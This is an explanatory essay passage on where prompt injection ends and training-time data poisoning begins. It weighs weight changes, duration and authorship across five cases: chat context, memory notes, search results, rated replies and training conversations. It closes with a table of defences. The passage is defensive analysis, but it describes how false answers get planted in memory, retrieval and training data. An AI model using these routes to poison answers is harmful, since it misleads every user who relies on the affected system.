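On one view, training-time influence begins when a false answer changes the model's stored weights. The word "stored" is necessary because the effect of any context can be described mathematically as a temporary change to the weights. A developer can check whether the stored weights changed by comparing the files from before and after. The boundary also matches the large difference in cost between starting a new chat and retraining a model.

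Most cases are easy to classify by whether the model's weights change. False answers in a long chat, a memory note or a search result don't change the weights, but a conversation that a company trains on can. A reply that a user has rated is harder to classify, because the company may later train on the rating or discard it. The user does the same thing either way, and the test depends on what happens afterward, so the company can't use it to classify the rating when it arrives.

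The test also does not depend on how long an effect lasts. A memory note that misleads someone for a year is classed as prompt injection, along with a line they pasted once. An experimental system that trains a small adapter during a chat and then discards it crosses into training-time influence, although the effect ends with the session.

### How long does the effect last?

On the second view, there is no boundary between prompt injection and training-time influence, only effects that last for a longer or shorter time, because someone who keeps getting a wrong answer may not care which file it comes from. The effect of a false answer in a long chat would usually be relatively short and that of a conversation used for training relatively long, with memory notes and search results in between.

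The best argument for this view is that a falsehood in search results can outlast one trained into a model. Archived copies can keep a false phone number in circulation, so it may still appear in search results after a developer replaces a version of a model that is only a few months old. From the weights alone, we would probably expect the trained falsehood to last longer.

But duration leaves out how many people the falsehood reaches. A memory note might mislead one person for a year, while a search result might mislead a million people for a day, and no single scale ranks them. The rated reply has no definite rank either, since it may have no effect or may affect every user of the next model. Duration is also usually known only afterwards, too late to choose a defence.

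### Who was allowed to write it?

The third view concerns the moment when the text arrives. Models rely on memory, search results and training data, and the danger comes from people who can write to one of these without the authority to do so. David C, citing an online discussion, recommends that a model handling someone's text have no more privileges than that person. For example, an assistant that reads emails from strangers shouldn't be able to use tools that a stranger couldn't use.

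One could extend the rule from actions to facts. A stranger's comment might be enough to support a restaurant tip, but not a bank's phone number. This approach doesn't require software to recognise which statements are false, which filters do poorly, and it works the same way for a memory store and a training set.

Users may write what they like in a long chat, so someone who pastes in 200 wrong answers about capital cities is not intruding unless they use them to get around the operator's rules. The same applies to a memory note that the user asked for. A note that the assistant saved because of a web page is an intrusion, even if the wording is identical.

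To apply this view to search results, we have to ask both who could write the text and how much authority the system then gave it. The fraudsters had no right to put files on the Rutgers website. Anyone may comment on Reddit, though, and the problem in the Reddit study was that the agents treated a passing comment as a recommendation.

The same two questions apply to the rated reply. Companies invite users to rate replies, so users have permission to give their opinion of a reply, but that permission shouldn't let one person decide what the model tells everyone about Australia. A conversation that a company later uses for training is similar. The user wrote it to get help, or perhaps as a joke, and it became training material only because the company chose to use it.

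This view is weaker once something has gone wrong. A record of who wrote a false example helps a developer find others from the same account, but it doesn't undo their effect on the weights. People who are allowed to contribute can also submit false answers by mistake.

### The five cases

Only the first view gives a point where prompt injection ends, and it works best when we apply it to each effect separately rather than to a page or a person. The page of wrong capitals can then be an injection, in the loose sense, for one assistant and data poisoning for another model in the same week. The third view is more useful for choosing a defence, because a company can check who wrote a text before it does any harm. Duration, like the number of people affected, is best treated as a measure of the damage.

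| Case | Where the false answer is | Whose answers it can affect | How long it lasts | What undoes it | Which defence applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chat | The context of one conversation | That user's | Until the text drops out or the chat ends | Starting a new conversation | Warnings that mark pasted text as untrusted, and training against planted errors |
| Stored memory | Notes outside the model | That user's in later chats, or a team's if it shares the memory | Until someone deletes the note and its copies | Deleting the note, its copies and its source | Checks before saving, source labels, and limits on what a note can authorise |
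| Search result | A web page or document collection | Anyone's whose question brings it up | As long as the search can find the page or a copy | Correcting, removing or blocking the page and its copies | Moderation, and less authority for sources that anyone can edit |
| Rated reply | A feedback log, and possibly the weights later | Nobody's at first, then everyone's who uses a model trained on it | Until the company discards it, or as long as the trained model and its successors are in use | Discarding the rating, or rollback or retraining once it is in the weights | Limits per account and per claim, and a separate check for correctness |
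| Conversation later used for training | A training set, then the weights of a later version | Everyone's who uses that version | As long as that version and its successors are in use | Rollback, or retraining without the conversation | Filtering, provenance records, and factual comparison of the old and new versions before release |
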